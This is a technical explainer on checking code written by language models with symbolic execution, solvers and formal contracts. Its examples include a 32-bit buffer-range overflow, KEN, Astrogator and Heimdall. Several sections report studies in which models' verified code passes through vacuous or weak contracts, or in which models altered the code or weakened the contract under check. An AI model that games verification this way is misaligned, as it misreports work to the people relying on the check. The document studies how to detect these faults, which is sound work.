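# Using symbolic execution feedback to catch errors in code written by language models

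## What symbolic execution is and how it can check a language model's code

In symbolic execution, a tool runs a program with unknowns in place of input values, so that one run covers every input that takes the same path through the code. The method dates from the 1970s, and programmers use it mostly to find bugs and generate tests. Since about 2023, researchers have also used it to correct code written by language models. The model writes a version of the program, called a candidate. A tool called the checker then runs the candidate symbolically to look for inputs that cause errors, and the model uses the errors it finds to rewrite the program. This cycle is called the loop, or in some papers the verifier-in-the-loop design.

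The checker compares the candidate with a reference, which determines what counts as misbehaviour. The reference may be a general rule such as "no crash", an older program that does the same job, a set of tests, or a contract, which is a machine-checkable statement of what the program must do.

Language models are poor judges of whether code is correct, although asking a second model would take fewer resources than symbolic execution. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports 6,994 answers from 14 models to questions about whether a program satisfies a given property, such as memory safety. The models got 1,217 wrong, and in 1,069 of those they passed a program that violates the property. The most common cause, at 44% of these false passes, was a missed edge case, where the model followed the program's usual behavior and didn't consider the input that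 breaks it. Symbolic execution systematically searches for such inputs.

### A buffer-range check, step by step

Suppose a program keeps data in a buffer of `capacity` bytes, and a caller requests `length` bytes starting at position `offset`. Before copying anything, the program must check that the request lies inside the buffer. The example comes from Hu, Wang and Leach (2026), in *Revisiting Re-executability*, whose system SymDec uses a language model to repair decompiled code. All three numbers are 32-bit unsigned integers, so they run from 0 to 4,294,967,295. In C, the correct version and a faulty candidate come to one line each:

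```c
/* correct version, used as the reference */
return offset <= capacity && length <= capacity - offset;

/* candidate */
return offset + length <= capacity;
```

The candidate's simplification is valid in ordinary arithmetic but can fail in 32-bit arithmetic, where a sum of 2³² or more wraps around and starts again from 0.

An ordinary run of the correct version might take offset 10, length 20 and capacity 64, and return "accept". A symbolic run starts with three unknowns, *o*, *n* and *c*. When execution reaches the test `offset <= capacity`, *o* ≤ *c* could be true or false, so the engine (the part of the checker that does the symbolic execution) copies the program's state and follows both branches. It records *o* ≤ *c* on one branch and *o* > *c* on the other. The conditions recorded along a path form its path condition. Any input that satisfies the path condition makes the program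 follow that path, so, as *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) puts it, one symbolic path may correspond to many real executions.

The two programs have five paths between them:

| Program | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct version | *o* > *c* | reject |
| Correct version | *o* ≤ *c* and *n* > *c* − *o* | reject |
| Correct version | *o* ≤ *c* and *n* ≤ *c* − *o* | accept |
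| Candidate | (*o* + *n*) mod 2³² ≤ *c* | accept |
| Candidate | (*o* + *n*) mod 2³² > *c* | reject |

The engine then needs a solver, a program that takes a formula and finds values that satisfy it, shows that there are none, or stops without an answer. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) gives the example *x* × 2 = 12, for which a solver returns *x* = 6. According to the same survey, symbolic execution dates from the 1970s but took decades to become practical because it depends on solving path conditions, and no solver at the time of James King's early work could handle the formulas that real programs produce. Newer solvers such as STP and Z3 can, though some kinds of formula, such as those with non-linear arithmetic, remain hard. Engines also use the solver to discard impossible paths. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) gives the example of a path condition that requires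 an input to be both at most 0 and greater than 1. No real run can take that path, so the engine drops it.

To compare the two programs, the checker takes one path from each, joins their path conditions, and adds the requirement that the results differ. There are six pairs of paths. In three of them, both programs return the same result, so the solver only needs to check the other three.

One of them asks whether the candidate ever rejects a request that the correct version accepts:

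*o* ≤ *c*, *n* ≤ *c* − *o*, (*o* + *n*) mod 2³² > *c*

No values satisfy this. If *n* is at most *c* − *o*, the true sum is at most *c*, which fits in 32 bits, so the sum never wraps and cannot exceed *c*. The solver has therefore shown, for all inputs at once, that the candidate never rejects a legitimate request.

The dangerous direction is the opposite one, where the correct version rejects and the candidate accepts:

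*o* ≤ *c*, *n* > *c* − *o*, (*o* + *n*) mod 2³² ≤ *c*

Here the solver finds a solution, such as offset 1 and length 4,294,967,295 with a capacity of 64. The offset and length add up to 2³², which wraps to 0, and 0 ≤ 64, so the candidate accepts a request for four gigabytes from a 64-byte buffer. The correct version compares the length with 63 and rejects the request. The remaining query, where the offset is already beyond the end of the buffer, also has solutions, such as offset 100 and length 4,294,967,196. An input like these, on which the candidate and the reference give different results, is called a counterexample. The checker then runs both real programs on the counterexample, a step called replay, to confirm that the error also occurs outside the engine's model.

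The checker catches the faulty candidate only because the solver treats the numbers as 32-bit integers that wrap on overflow. If the engine had translated them into ordinary whole numbers, the two conditions would have been equivalent and the checker would have passed the candidate. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Parallel Symbolic Execution with Continuations*, state the general requirement that symbolic paths be sound, meaning that every real execution falls under one of them, and complete, meaning that every path corresponds to real executions. An engine that misses behaviour lets errors through, while one that invents behaviour raises false alarms, and replay catches only the false alarms.

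Ordinary tests would probably have missed the bug. A careful programmer tries a request well inside the buffer, one that fits exactly, one that is a byte too long, and perhaps an empty one at the very end. The two versions agree on all of these, and in Hu and colleagues' example the candidate passes every supplied test, including the boundary cases. With capacity 64 and offset 1, only one length out of more than four billion makes the programs behave differently. With the capacity still at 64, random offsets and lengths would expose the bug about once in 66 million tries. Testers miss it because they choose realistic buffer sizes. If the capacity were also drawn at random from the full 32-bit range, about a third of all draws would expose it.

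### How it differs from testing, fuzzing and proof

Testing runs the program on inputs that somebody chose, and a pass shows only that the program behaves as expected on those inputs. Fuzzing generates inputs automatically, often millions of them, typically by mutating earlier inputs and keeping those that reach new code. It needs no logical model of the program, but it finds a bug only if it happens to generate an input that triggers it.

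Symbolic execution builds a formula for each path. Bounded model checking instead unrolls every loop a fixed number of times and translates the whole program into one formula, so its guarantee doesn't cover executions that run a loop more times than that.

Deductive proof covers all inputs and any number of loop iterations, but it requires much more writing. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the author writes contracts and loop invariants (facts that hold on every pass through a loop), and a solver uses them to try to prove the code correct. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author supplies the proof itself, by hand or with automation, and a small trusted program checks each step. A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), which tests language models on Dafny, defines a verification failure as syntactically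 correct code that the solver cannot prove. Such code may be right but lack an invariant the solver needs. A confirmed counterexample shows that the code is wrong and gives the model a specific input to work on.

### Three tools that share a name

The phrase "symbolic execution environment" covers three kinds of tool, and a pass means something different in each.

Symbolic execution usually means using an engine that explores paths and sends formulas to a solver, as in the buffer example. KLEE, which Wei and colleagues describe as the de facto standard, works on LLVM code, the intermediate form that the Clang compiler produces from C. angr works on compiled binaries, so it needs no source code. If such an engine finishes every path and the solver settles every query, the result holds for all inputs in the modelled range. Often the engine does not finish, because the number of paths multiplies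 with every branch and loop (path explosion), so engines run under limits. *Guiding Symbolic Execution with Static Analysis and LLMs for Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) limits KLEE to 300 seconds a run and a depth of 1,000. When an engine stops early, the errors it has found are still established, but the lack of reported errors on the remaining paths is little evidence that those paths are error-free.

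Calls to outside code are also difficult to check, because the engine needs a description of what each call does. In *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, Li, Meng and Duck (2025) propose avoiding this problem by still dividing the program into paths but replacing the solver with a language model, which reads each path as ordinary code. Their tool can handle programs that KLEE cannot. However, its answers are only probably correct, not deduced, which matters to anyone building a checker because the solver-based method is also called symbolic execution.

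In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) present Astrogator, a symbolic interpreter for Ansible, a small language for configuring remote computers. The user describes a task in English and confirms a formal query that restates it. The interpreter then works out symbolically what the model's program would do and compares that with the query. The difference between a correct program and an incorrect one can be small. For example, to set an environment variable, a program should replace the line in a settings file that begins with `key=`, but some generated programs searched for lines beginning with `key`, which would also overwrite a variable called `keys`.

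This kind of checking suits small languages because many of them cannot express arbitrary computation, which makes verification tractable. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. A program that passes satisfies the query, provided the interpreter models Ansible correctly. The check does not cover anything the query leaves out, such as a file's owner and contents when the query only asks for the file to be created at some path.

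The last kind of tool uses no symbolic values. In *Executable but Wrong*, Ding (2026) checks programs in Strudel, a language for writing music in the browser. The evaluator runs a program for a fixed number of cycles (Strudel's unit of musical time), such as four, and records a trace of every event with its start and end as exact fractions. A checker then tests the trace against a contract such as "a kick drum on every quarter-cycle" and reports the contract as satisfied, violated or, if evidence is missing, unknown. The exact fractions prevent rounding errors from hiding a beat that comes slightly late. But no solver searches for bad inputs, and a pass covers only the traces that the evaluator recorded. Ding likewise limits the claim to a finite horizon and a subset of the language, and compares the method to bounded model checking.

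### The loop and its ancestor

Whichever tool does the checking, the loop around it has much the same shape:

```
  task                     CHECKER
    |              +----------------------+
    v              | parse and compile    |
 +-------+         | run tests            |
 | model |-------->| symbolic execution   |---> satisfied:
 +-------+ candi-  |   and solver         |     accept
    ^      date    | replay               |
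    |              +----------------------+
    |                 ^              |
    |             reference          | violated
    |                                | or unknown
    |                                v
    +------ error report <----- budget left? ---> no: stop
```

The checks that take the least compute run first. The faulty buffer check would compile and pass its tests, and only the solver would find the offset and length that break it. After replay, the error report gives the model that input and the two conflicting results. The model's next version then goes through the whole checker again, since a repair can easily break something that worked before. One report followed by one new candidate makes a round. In Ding's design, as in SymDec, a candidate counts as finished only after the checker has examined that exact version, so the model doesn't decide when the loop ends.

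This arrangement descends from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced in 2006. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze, 2025) traces earlier work on generating programs automatically to Cordell Green in 1969. That work treated the task as theorem proving. The system proved that for every input *x* there is an output *z* satisfying a required relation *R*(*x*, *z*), then extracted the program from the proof. This took a complete formal specification, which was often as hard to write as the code. CEGIS still needs a specification, but it divides the search between a synthesizer and a verifier. The synthesizer finds a program that is right on a small set of inputs, and the verifier looks for any input on which that program fails. The failing input is added to the set, and the synthesizer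 tries again. Since the synthesizer typically works by constraint solving, each new program is certain to handle every counterexample found so far, and the process must end if there are finitely many possible programs. Replacing the synthesizer with a language model allows far larger programs in ordinary programming languages, but loses both guarantees. The model may well reintroduce an error from an earlier round, so it is worth keeping old counterexamples and rerunning them as tests.

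### KEN and Kgent

*KEN* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that joins all these parts to write kernel extensions from plain English. *Kgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter account of the system under a new name. The extensions are eBPF programs, small pieces of code that the Linux kernel runs when an event occurs, such as a system call or a new network connection. The kernel has its own verifier, which rejects unsafe memory access and unbounded loops but doesn't check whether the program does what the user wanted.

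KEN first prompts GPT-4 to write a candidate program, then prompts it again to annotate the program with assumptions about what the kernel supplies and assertions about what the program must achieve. The model draws these from the user's request and an automatically generated collection of facts about kernel functions. SeaHorn, a symbolic execution tool that uses the Z3 solver, then checks whether any assertion can fail. If one can, or if the check times out, KEN adds the resulting message to the prompt and has the model try again. A program that passes goes to the kernel's verifier, and KEN returns any errors to the model in the same way. By default, KEN asks the user for more detail after three failed attempts.

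Both papers use the example of a request to print the addresses and ports of new TCP connections, with ports in host byte order (the order in which the machine stores the bytes of a number). The first candidate program printed both port fields unchanged. This failed the assertions because the model's annotations required the bytes of both to be swapped. The second candidate swapped both and passed, but it prints the wrong source port. In the Linux kernel, only the destination port needs swapping, because the source port field is already in host order. The solver worked correctly, but the model's annotation for the source port was wrong.

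Zheng and colleagues tested the system ten times on each of 40 prompts and judged the resulting programs by reading them. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Configuration | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Nothing accepted | Wrong, as share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the kernel's verifier | 30% | 2.5% | 67.5% | 8% |
| with feedback | 60% | 7.5% | 32.5% | 11% |
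| with feedback and symbolic execution | 77.5% | 5% | 17.5% | 6% |
| full system, with example programs | 80% | 2.5% | 17.5% | 3% |

The main result is the rise from 30% to 80%. More than half of that rise came from feedback alone, before symbolic execution was added, but feedback also tripled the rate of wrong programs that were accepted. Given more attempts against a verifier that checks only safety, the model produced more programs that were safe but useless. Symbolic execution added another 17.5 points and brought the rate of wrong acceptances back down. With 40 prompts, though, each prompt accounts for 2.5 points, so the differences in the "accepted but wrong" column are slight. The experiment also cannot separate the solver's contribution from that of the model-written conditions, because one is useless without the other.

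Zheng and colleagues recognized that a model writing the conditions for its own code could write ones that any program satisfies, in which case passing the check would not show that the code is correct (a vacuous pass). They found few wrong acceptances and concluded that this was not happening. They also reported that the symbolic engine rarely finished on extensions written in C with the standard library libbpf, so KEN writes in bpftrace, a compact scripting language.

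By 2026 symbolic execution could handle libbpf programs. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate 115 of them from C into Rust, a language whose compiler rules out many memory errors, and treated the original C programs as the reference. It extended angr to execute the compiled kernel code symbolically, then used Z3 to search for any input on which the two versions could differ in return value, stored data or output. Z3 showed that no such input existed for 109 programs, leaving aside executions that trigger certain declared safety failures. It proved equivalence for only some entry points in three more, and the remaining three were too large for the engine. The differences Z3 found also exposed nine bugs in the C originals, two of which leaked kernel memory addresses that attackers could use. A repair loop that treated the originals as correct would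 have prompted the model to put those bugs back.

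## Choosing what the generated code is checked against

A checker only finds differences between the generated code and its reference, so the first decision in building a feedback loop is where to get the reference. The options differ in how much work they take and which errors they miss.

### General rules, older programs and tests

General rules such as "no crash", "no access outside an array" and "every loop ends" take the least work, because they apply to any program and don't have to be written for each task. A symbolic execution engine can look for violations as soon as it has the code. But a sorting function that always returns an empty list breaks none of these rules. KEN had the same problem when its only feedback came from the kernel's safety verifier. General rules make a good first stage, but they are enough on their own only if crashes and unsafe accesses are the only concern.

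An older program is a much stronger reference. When the task is to translate, decompile or speed up existing code, the solver can compare the old and new versions directly, and nobody needs to write a contract. The next section describes such a comparison with an original binary. But the old program's bugs become part of the reference, as happened with Heimdall's C originals. Most requests for new code also have no older program to compare against.

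Some teams have a language model write a formal model of the existing program and then prove properties of that formal model. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) warns that the proof covers the language model's reading of the code, which may leave out an error path. It cites a test on Etcd, a data store that uses an algorithm called Raft to keep its copies in agreement. When Claude was asked for a specification of Etcd's implementation, it returned essentially the one printed in the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the formal model and the real program on the same generated inputs, which catches some mistakes with little effort but doesn't prove that the two agree.

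Tests are the reference programmers are most likely to already have, but even a sensible test can pass for the wrong reason. For example, a tester might run `import numpy` to check that the Python library numpy is installed, but the import also succeeds if the current directory contains a file called `numpy.py`.

If the model writes the tests, it may also get the expected answers wrong. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked language models for test suites in a single attempt, without extended reasoning. The suites accepted only 19–42% of the correct solutions, because the models had invented requirements not stated in the task. The same models were fairly good at judging whether a given solution was correct, and at choosing inputs that exposed errors. When the researchers replaced each wrong expected value with the output of a reference program, the suites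 still caught 94% of the wrong solutions. So the model can propose inputs, but the expected outputs should come from another source. In a correction loop, a wrong expected output is worse than a missing test, since the model will change correct code to match it.

### A query that the user confirms: Astrogator

Astrogator, the Ansible checker from the previous section, takes its reference from the user. Its developers argue that nothing can replace this step, because only users know what they meant. In their example, the request "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean duplicating the file on the remote machine, sending it there from the controller (the machine that runs Ansible), or fetching it from the remote machine to the controller. The developers intended the first meaning, but all six language models they prompted wrote code for the second.

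The user therefore confirms a formal query, written in a small language that resembles English:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

A query consists of a verb, a description and some arguments, and it can include conditions such as `if os is Debian`. Users can write `install numpy` without knowing technical names, because a knowledge base supplies the package name, which on Debian is `python3-numpy`. The developers filled the knowledge base by hand instead of asking a language model, which might give a plausible but wrong name. If queries required the package name, users could confirm a wrong query without noticing.

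Astrogator translates both the query and the candidate into a simple language for reading and changing the state of a computer. The symbolic interpreter then runs each on a machine whose initial state is unknown. If the program reads the owner of a file, the interpreter introduces a new unknown for the owner. If the program tests whether a file exists, the interpreter follows both branches. This produces a set of cases, each with an assumption about the initial state and a list of changes to it.

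For every case in the query, the candidate must have a case whose assumptions don't conflict with the query's and whose changes include every change the query requires. If Astrogator compared only final states instead of changes, a candidate could satisfy a query to create a file by assuming that the file already existed.

The candidate may also assume or do more than the query says. Some flexibility is necessary because queries leave things out. For example, a program that clones a git repository might sensibly install git first. Astrogator collects these extra assumptions and actions for the user to review.

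To test the system, its developers had six language models write ten programs for each of 21 tasks, then ran the programs on virtual machines to see which worked. The developers wrote the queries themselves, so the results don't reflect mistakes that a user or a model might make in writing them.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

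A user sees only whether Astrogator accepted a program, and 70 of the 347 programs it accepted, about one in five, were wrong. That share is high partly because only 27% of the models' programs were correct. If 80% had been correct, and Astrogator had accepted correct and incorrect programs at the same rates as before, about 2% of accepted programs would have been wrong. But better models probably make subtler mistakes, so those rates might change. Most of the incorrect programs, 643 of the 926, failed to parse or to run properly, so a trial run would have caught many of them without symbolic execution.

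Of the 70 wrong acceptances, 49 came from one task, copying a file to another location on the remote machine. The models' code copied the file from the controller instead, and Astrogator accepted this because the result would be right if the controller's file had the right contents. Without that task, 93% of the accepted programs were correct. Five other programs gave a new directory to a user who didn't exist. Seven did something extra and harmful, such as overwriting a file that they should have created only if it was missing, or always rebooting when the request was to reboot only if needed.

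In nearly all these cases, the problem was an extra assumption or action of the kind Astrogator lists for review. In the experiment, every program that matched its query was accepted, regardless of what was on its list. A builder who copies the design should show the user the list and treat the verdict as unknown until the user approves the list.

Of the 57 wrong rejections, 39 occurred because the knowledge base listed only one correct answer where several would work. It accepted `LC_ALL=C` in a settings file but not `LC_ALL="C"`, and it required the address of a git repository to end in `.git`. The other 18 programs used features that Astrogator doesn't support, half of them shell commands. A false rejection wastes some of the user's time. In a loop, it also sends the model a report of a nonexistent error, and the model may damage a working program while trying to fix it.

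### Contracts that the model writes

Confirming a query is practical for small tasks in a small language. For general-purpose code, many systems have the model write the contract as well. A contract usually has a precondition, which states what inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what the output must be. Either can be too strict or too loose. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, or returns −1 if the number is absent:

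| Fault | Example | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | bars lists that contain a number twice | never examines some valid inputs |
| Precondition too loose | allows unsorted lists | blames the program for inputs it need not handle |
| Postcondition too strict | doesn't allow −1 | rejects correct programs |
| Postcondition too loose | allows any matching position, not just the first | accepts wrong programs |

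Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write contracts for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a contract that passed all their tests for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex did so for 57.8%. It would have scored 77% if the tests had included only inputs and outputs that a contract should accept, so most of its additional failures compared with Gemini were contracts that allowed too much.

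Writing a correct contract seems harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could solve 153 of 187 problems in Python, even though it had written a faulty contract for each of them. When asked to review its own contracts, the model still approved 49 of 191 faulty ones.

### "Verified but Vacuous"

In a loop, a loose postcondition is the most dangerous of these faults because it produces a pass, and the loop stops. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that the word "verified" covers three separate properties:

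- **Accepted:** the verifier reports no errors.
- **Bound to the specification:** the program's postcondition refers to a condition defined in the separate specification file.
- **Faithful to the request:** the specification captures what the user asked for.

Their example is a program that returns the largest number in a list. In Dafny, a method's postconditions appear in `ensures` clauses. Suppose the specification file defines "maximum" correctly, under the name `MaxCorrect`, but the method has no `ensures` clause. Dafny will accept the method whatever number it returns, because nothing connects the method to the definition. Dafny then checks the method only against general rules, such as the requirement that it terminate.

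Alternatively, the method may refer to `MaxCorrect`, but the definition may be too weak. In Dafny this comes to something like:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, result: int) {
  result >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, result)
{
  result := 0;
}
```

For the list [5, 3, 7], this method returns 0. Dafny accepts it, and the proof is bound to the specification, but the answer is wrong. A faithful definition needs two conditions:

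```dafny
result in nums && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= result
```

The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger than it. The method could return 3 if only the first condition were checked, and 8 if only the second were.

To find out how often proofs lack a link to the specification, Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a published system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts per problem. The last two columns give shares of the accepted programs.

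| Problem set | Accepted | With any `ensures` clause | Bound to the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example showed a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program full of `expect` statements, which Dafny checks only when the program runs. The model's output followed the same pattern. Most of the code was right, with 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passing the benchmark's basic tests, but Dafny's acceptance provided hardly any evidence that it was correct.

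Vempaty and colleagues caution that an unbound proof can still be meaningful. A method that doubles a number might have the clause `ensures r == 2 * x`, which describes the result completely but counts as unbound because it mentions nothing from a specification file. But a method that refers to a named condition counts as bound even if that condition is always true. The 1.9% therefore measures how often the programs followed one convention. The share with any `ensures` clause, 5.3%, is the safer figure, since a method without one places no requirement on its result.

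The second experiment used Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, which rejects unbound proofs and sends them back to the model. They added this rule after an audit showed that about 27% of accepted components were unbound. They then used VCG to generate Rust programs in which every component had a bound proof, and ran hidden tests on them. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 programs failed (11.48%), and on another, 229 of 1,545 failed (14.82%).

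The most obvious explanation is a weak specification, though errors in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some of the failures. Further evidence points towards the specifications. Vempaty and colleagues took the 1,316 programs in the second set that had passed the hidden tests and examined their contracts, partly by running each postcondition on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 programs, or 41%, passed every check. The rest gave the right answers on the tests, but their contracts probably didn't describe those answers properly and might have accepted a wrong program too.

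*From Natural Language to Verified Code* reports the same fault in a smaller study of 11 problems and seven open models. It ran verified Dafny programs on test cases from uDebug, a website where competitive programmers share difficult inputs. The test cases exposed several programs that had passed verification with a weak specification, for example by returning a constant that happened to satisfy it, though the study gives no count. These test cases are useful evidence because they came from people outside the loop, while tests written by the same model might repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

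A verifier's pass rate can be a very misleading measure of the quality of Java contracts. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 contracts that a verifier had accepted, most written by language models and the rest by two older tools. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In 1,888 cases, the model had returned the original method without any contract. Another 5.6% came with altered code, so the verifier had checked a different program. Only 35.6% of the contracts accepted at least three-quarters of the right outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

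### Checks to run on a contract

A builder can catch many of these faults before using a contract to judge any code. The simplest check is whether the model changed anything it was supposed to leave alone. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) compares each output with the original to see whether the model altered the code or weakened the contract. In a loop, the checker can keep its own copy of the contract and ignore any edits the model makes to it.

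The next check is to look for a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues' test for bound proofs reads only the program text and takes less than ten milliseconds per component. A builder should also search for commands that switch off verification, such as Dafny's `{:axiom}` and `{:verify false}`.

The precondition should accept inputs known to be valid. If no input satisfies it, every program passes, because the verifier has no cases to check. Tolmach and Klaus give a mathematical example in which a model had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable.

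Houdini, one of the older tools in Misu and colleagues' study, proposes many conditions and deletes those the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the study, at 94% on one set of methods. But in 90.7% of its accepted contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid test input.

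The postcondition should be tested on both correct and incorrect outputs. Correct outputs reveal when it is too strict, and Chen and colleagues found it effective to discard any model-written checker that rejects a known correct answer. Recent models still write checkers that are too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check the work of AI agents, GPT-6 Astra's checkers rejected 545 of 1,566 correct outputs. Some checkers in that benchmark rejected every case, so a test with only incorrect outputs would have given them a perfect score.

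Wrong outputs reveal a contract that is too loose. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, show how to choose them, using a function that removes the element at a given position from a list. For the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and position 2, counting from 0, the right result is [1, 2, 4, 5]. Each wrong output below breaks one part of the postcondition:

| Wrong output | Part of the postcondition that should reject it |
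|---|---|
| [1, 2, 4] | the result is one element shorter than the original |
| [2, 2, 4, 5] | elements before the position stay the same |
| [1, 2, 4, 4] | elements after the position move one place to the left |

If the contract accepts [1, 2, 4, 4], the builder knows that it lacks the rule about later elements. Agarwal and colleagues call rejecting wrong outputs like this one "soundness", while Misu and colleagues call it "completeness".

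Several methods produce wrong outputs automatically. Misu and colleagues change the right answer slightly, for example by adding or subtracting 1 or 2, or replacing it with 0. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible mistakes, such as off-by-one results, and scores the contract by the share it rejects. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) tries random outputs and then small changes to the right one. If the contract accepts any of them, the system sends that output to the model as a counterexample, and the model revises the contract.

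Another method is to introduce bugs into a correct program and see whether the faulty versions violate the contract. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) did this with 420 methods from real Python and Java projects, using more than 20 faulty versions of each on average. They counted a postcondition as complete if it held for the original and failed for every faulty version. GPT-5 wrote complete postconditions for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. This method needs a correct program, so it is better suited to evaluating a contract-writing model in advance than to checking a contract for code that doesn't exist yet.

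The checker has to determine whether the contract accepts each output, whatever its source, and a failed proof doesn't show that the contract rejects it. Misu and colleagues replace the method's body with a stub that returns the chosen output for a fixed input. They then use the verifier to try to prove that the contract holds and, separately, that it doesn't. If neither proof succeeds, they leave the case out of the score. Agarwal and colleagues compile the contract into ordinary code and run it when the solver can't decide.

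The model can use the results of these checks to revise the contract, in a separate loop that runs before the main one. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents four scores showing whether the precondition and postcondition were too strict or too loose, then graded the final contracts on cases the agents hadn't seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks with an adequate postcondition rose from 60% to 75% on one set of methods and from 25% to 41% on a harder one.

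The drawbacks were that tasks took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long and stronger contracts were harder to prove. With Claude Code, the share of harder tasks that passed verification fell from 68% to 45%, although the share of adequate contracts rose from 23% to 28%. A builder who tracks only the pass rate would see this as a setback.

The quality of their examples limits these checks. Two experienced Java programmers rated 100 contracts by hand, and Misu and colleagues' measure matched their ratings on 67. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, so the precondition scores are worth checking too.

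Tasks with several right answers need care. If a program may return any shortest route between two places, a small change to one right answer may produce another, and the check will then count it as an error when a contract accepts that answer. Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem by taking outputs from real contest programs, including some that other competitors had broken, and using the contest site's judging software to identify wrong outputs.

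## Building a checker for syntax errors, crashes and wrong results

Once a builder has a reference, they can build the checker as a series of stages, from fastest to slowest. The table shows what five stages would do with faulty versions of the buffer-range check from the first section. That check should accept a request only if `offset <= capacity && length <= capacity - offset`.

| Stage | Faulty version it catches | What it returns |
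|---|---|---|
| Parse | `return offset + length <= ;` | the line and column of the syntax error |
| Compile | `return offset + size <= capacity;` (there is no `size`) | the compiler's message |
| Run the tests | `return offset + length < capacity;` | offset 0, length 64, capacity 64: expected "accept", got "reject" |
| Explore symbolically | `return offset + length <= capacity;` | a suspected counterexample: offset 1, length 4,294,967,295, capacity 64 |
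| Replay | the same version | the real results: "reject" from the reference, "accept" from the candidate |

If code fails either of the first two stages, the later stages have nothing to run. Code that doesn't parse can't compile, and engines such as KLEE and angr work on compiled code. C compilers parse and compile in one command. Python doesn't check names until a program runs, so the tests have to catch more errors in Python code.

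The tests catch wrong results and crashes, but some memory errors cause no visible crash. It therefore helps to compile the candidate with AddressSanitizer, a compiler option that stops a program at an invalid memory access. Generated code may also loop forever or delete files, so the checker should run it in a sandbox with a time limit. *SolidCoder* (Lee and Huang, 2026) describes a system for writing Python programs that stops each run after five seconds and restricts its access to files.

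SymDec, the system behind the buffer example, starts symbolic execution automatically only when all the tests pass. After a failed test, the model already has an error to fix, and symbolic execution might take two minutes to find another. The model can still request symbolic execution after a failure, since another counterexample may help it find the cause.

If the two programs give the same result when actually run on a suspected counterexample, the error is in the engine's model of the code, and that counterexample is no reason to repair the candidate.

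A confirmed counterexample should then be added to the tests, as in Lee and Huang's system, which stores every failing test and reruns them all after each change. When they removed this feature, GPT-4o's solve rate on CodeContests, a set of 165 competitive-programming problems, fell from 77.0% to 70.3%.

### Doing all the repair before one slow run

The order of the stages matters most when running a candidate is slow. In *Structural Verification for Reliable EDA Code Generation without Tool-in-the-Loop Debugging*, Jayasuriya, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) have a model write Python scripts for OpenROAD, an open-source program for laying out chips. A script must obtain objects from the design database in the right order. For example, it must get a block from the design before it can get a net (a set of connected wires) from the block. A script that skips a step may parse and fail only when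 OpenROAD runs it.

The system first has the model turn the user's request into a graph of the objects and steps required. It compares this graph with a list of the object types and relations that OpenROAD allows, and the model corrects any mismatch. The script then goes through four layers of checks:

1. It must parse as Python.
2. It must obtain objects in the order the graph requires, and allow for lookups that return nothing.
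3. The functions it calls must appear in the OpenROAD documentation that the system retrieved, and must suit the objects it calls them on.
4. A second prompt asks a language model whether the script does the whole task. This happens only if the first three layers pass.

When a layer fails, the system links the error to one part of the graph. It can then regenerate the script with a hint, look up the documentation for that step again, or rebuild the graph. It calls OpenROAD once, after all the repairs.

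With this design, 82.5% of the scripts ran successfully, compared with 76.0% for a loop that ran each candidate in OpenROAD and returned the errors to the model. The loop needed 1.77 calls per task and took 53.0 seconds, compared with 34.8 seconds for this design. Most of the benefit came from layers 2 and 3, which reached 79.2% without the language model's judgement.

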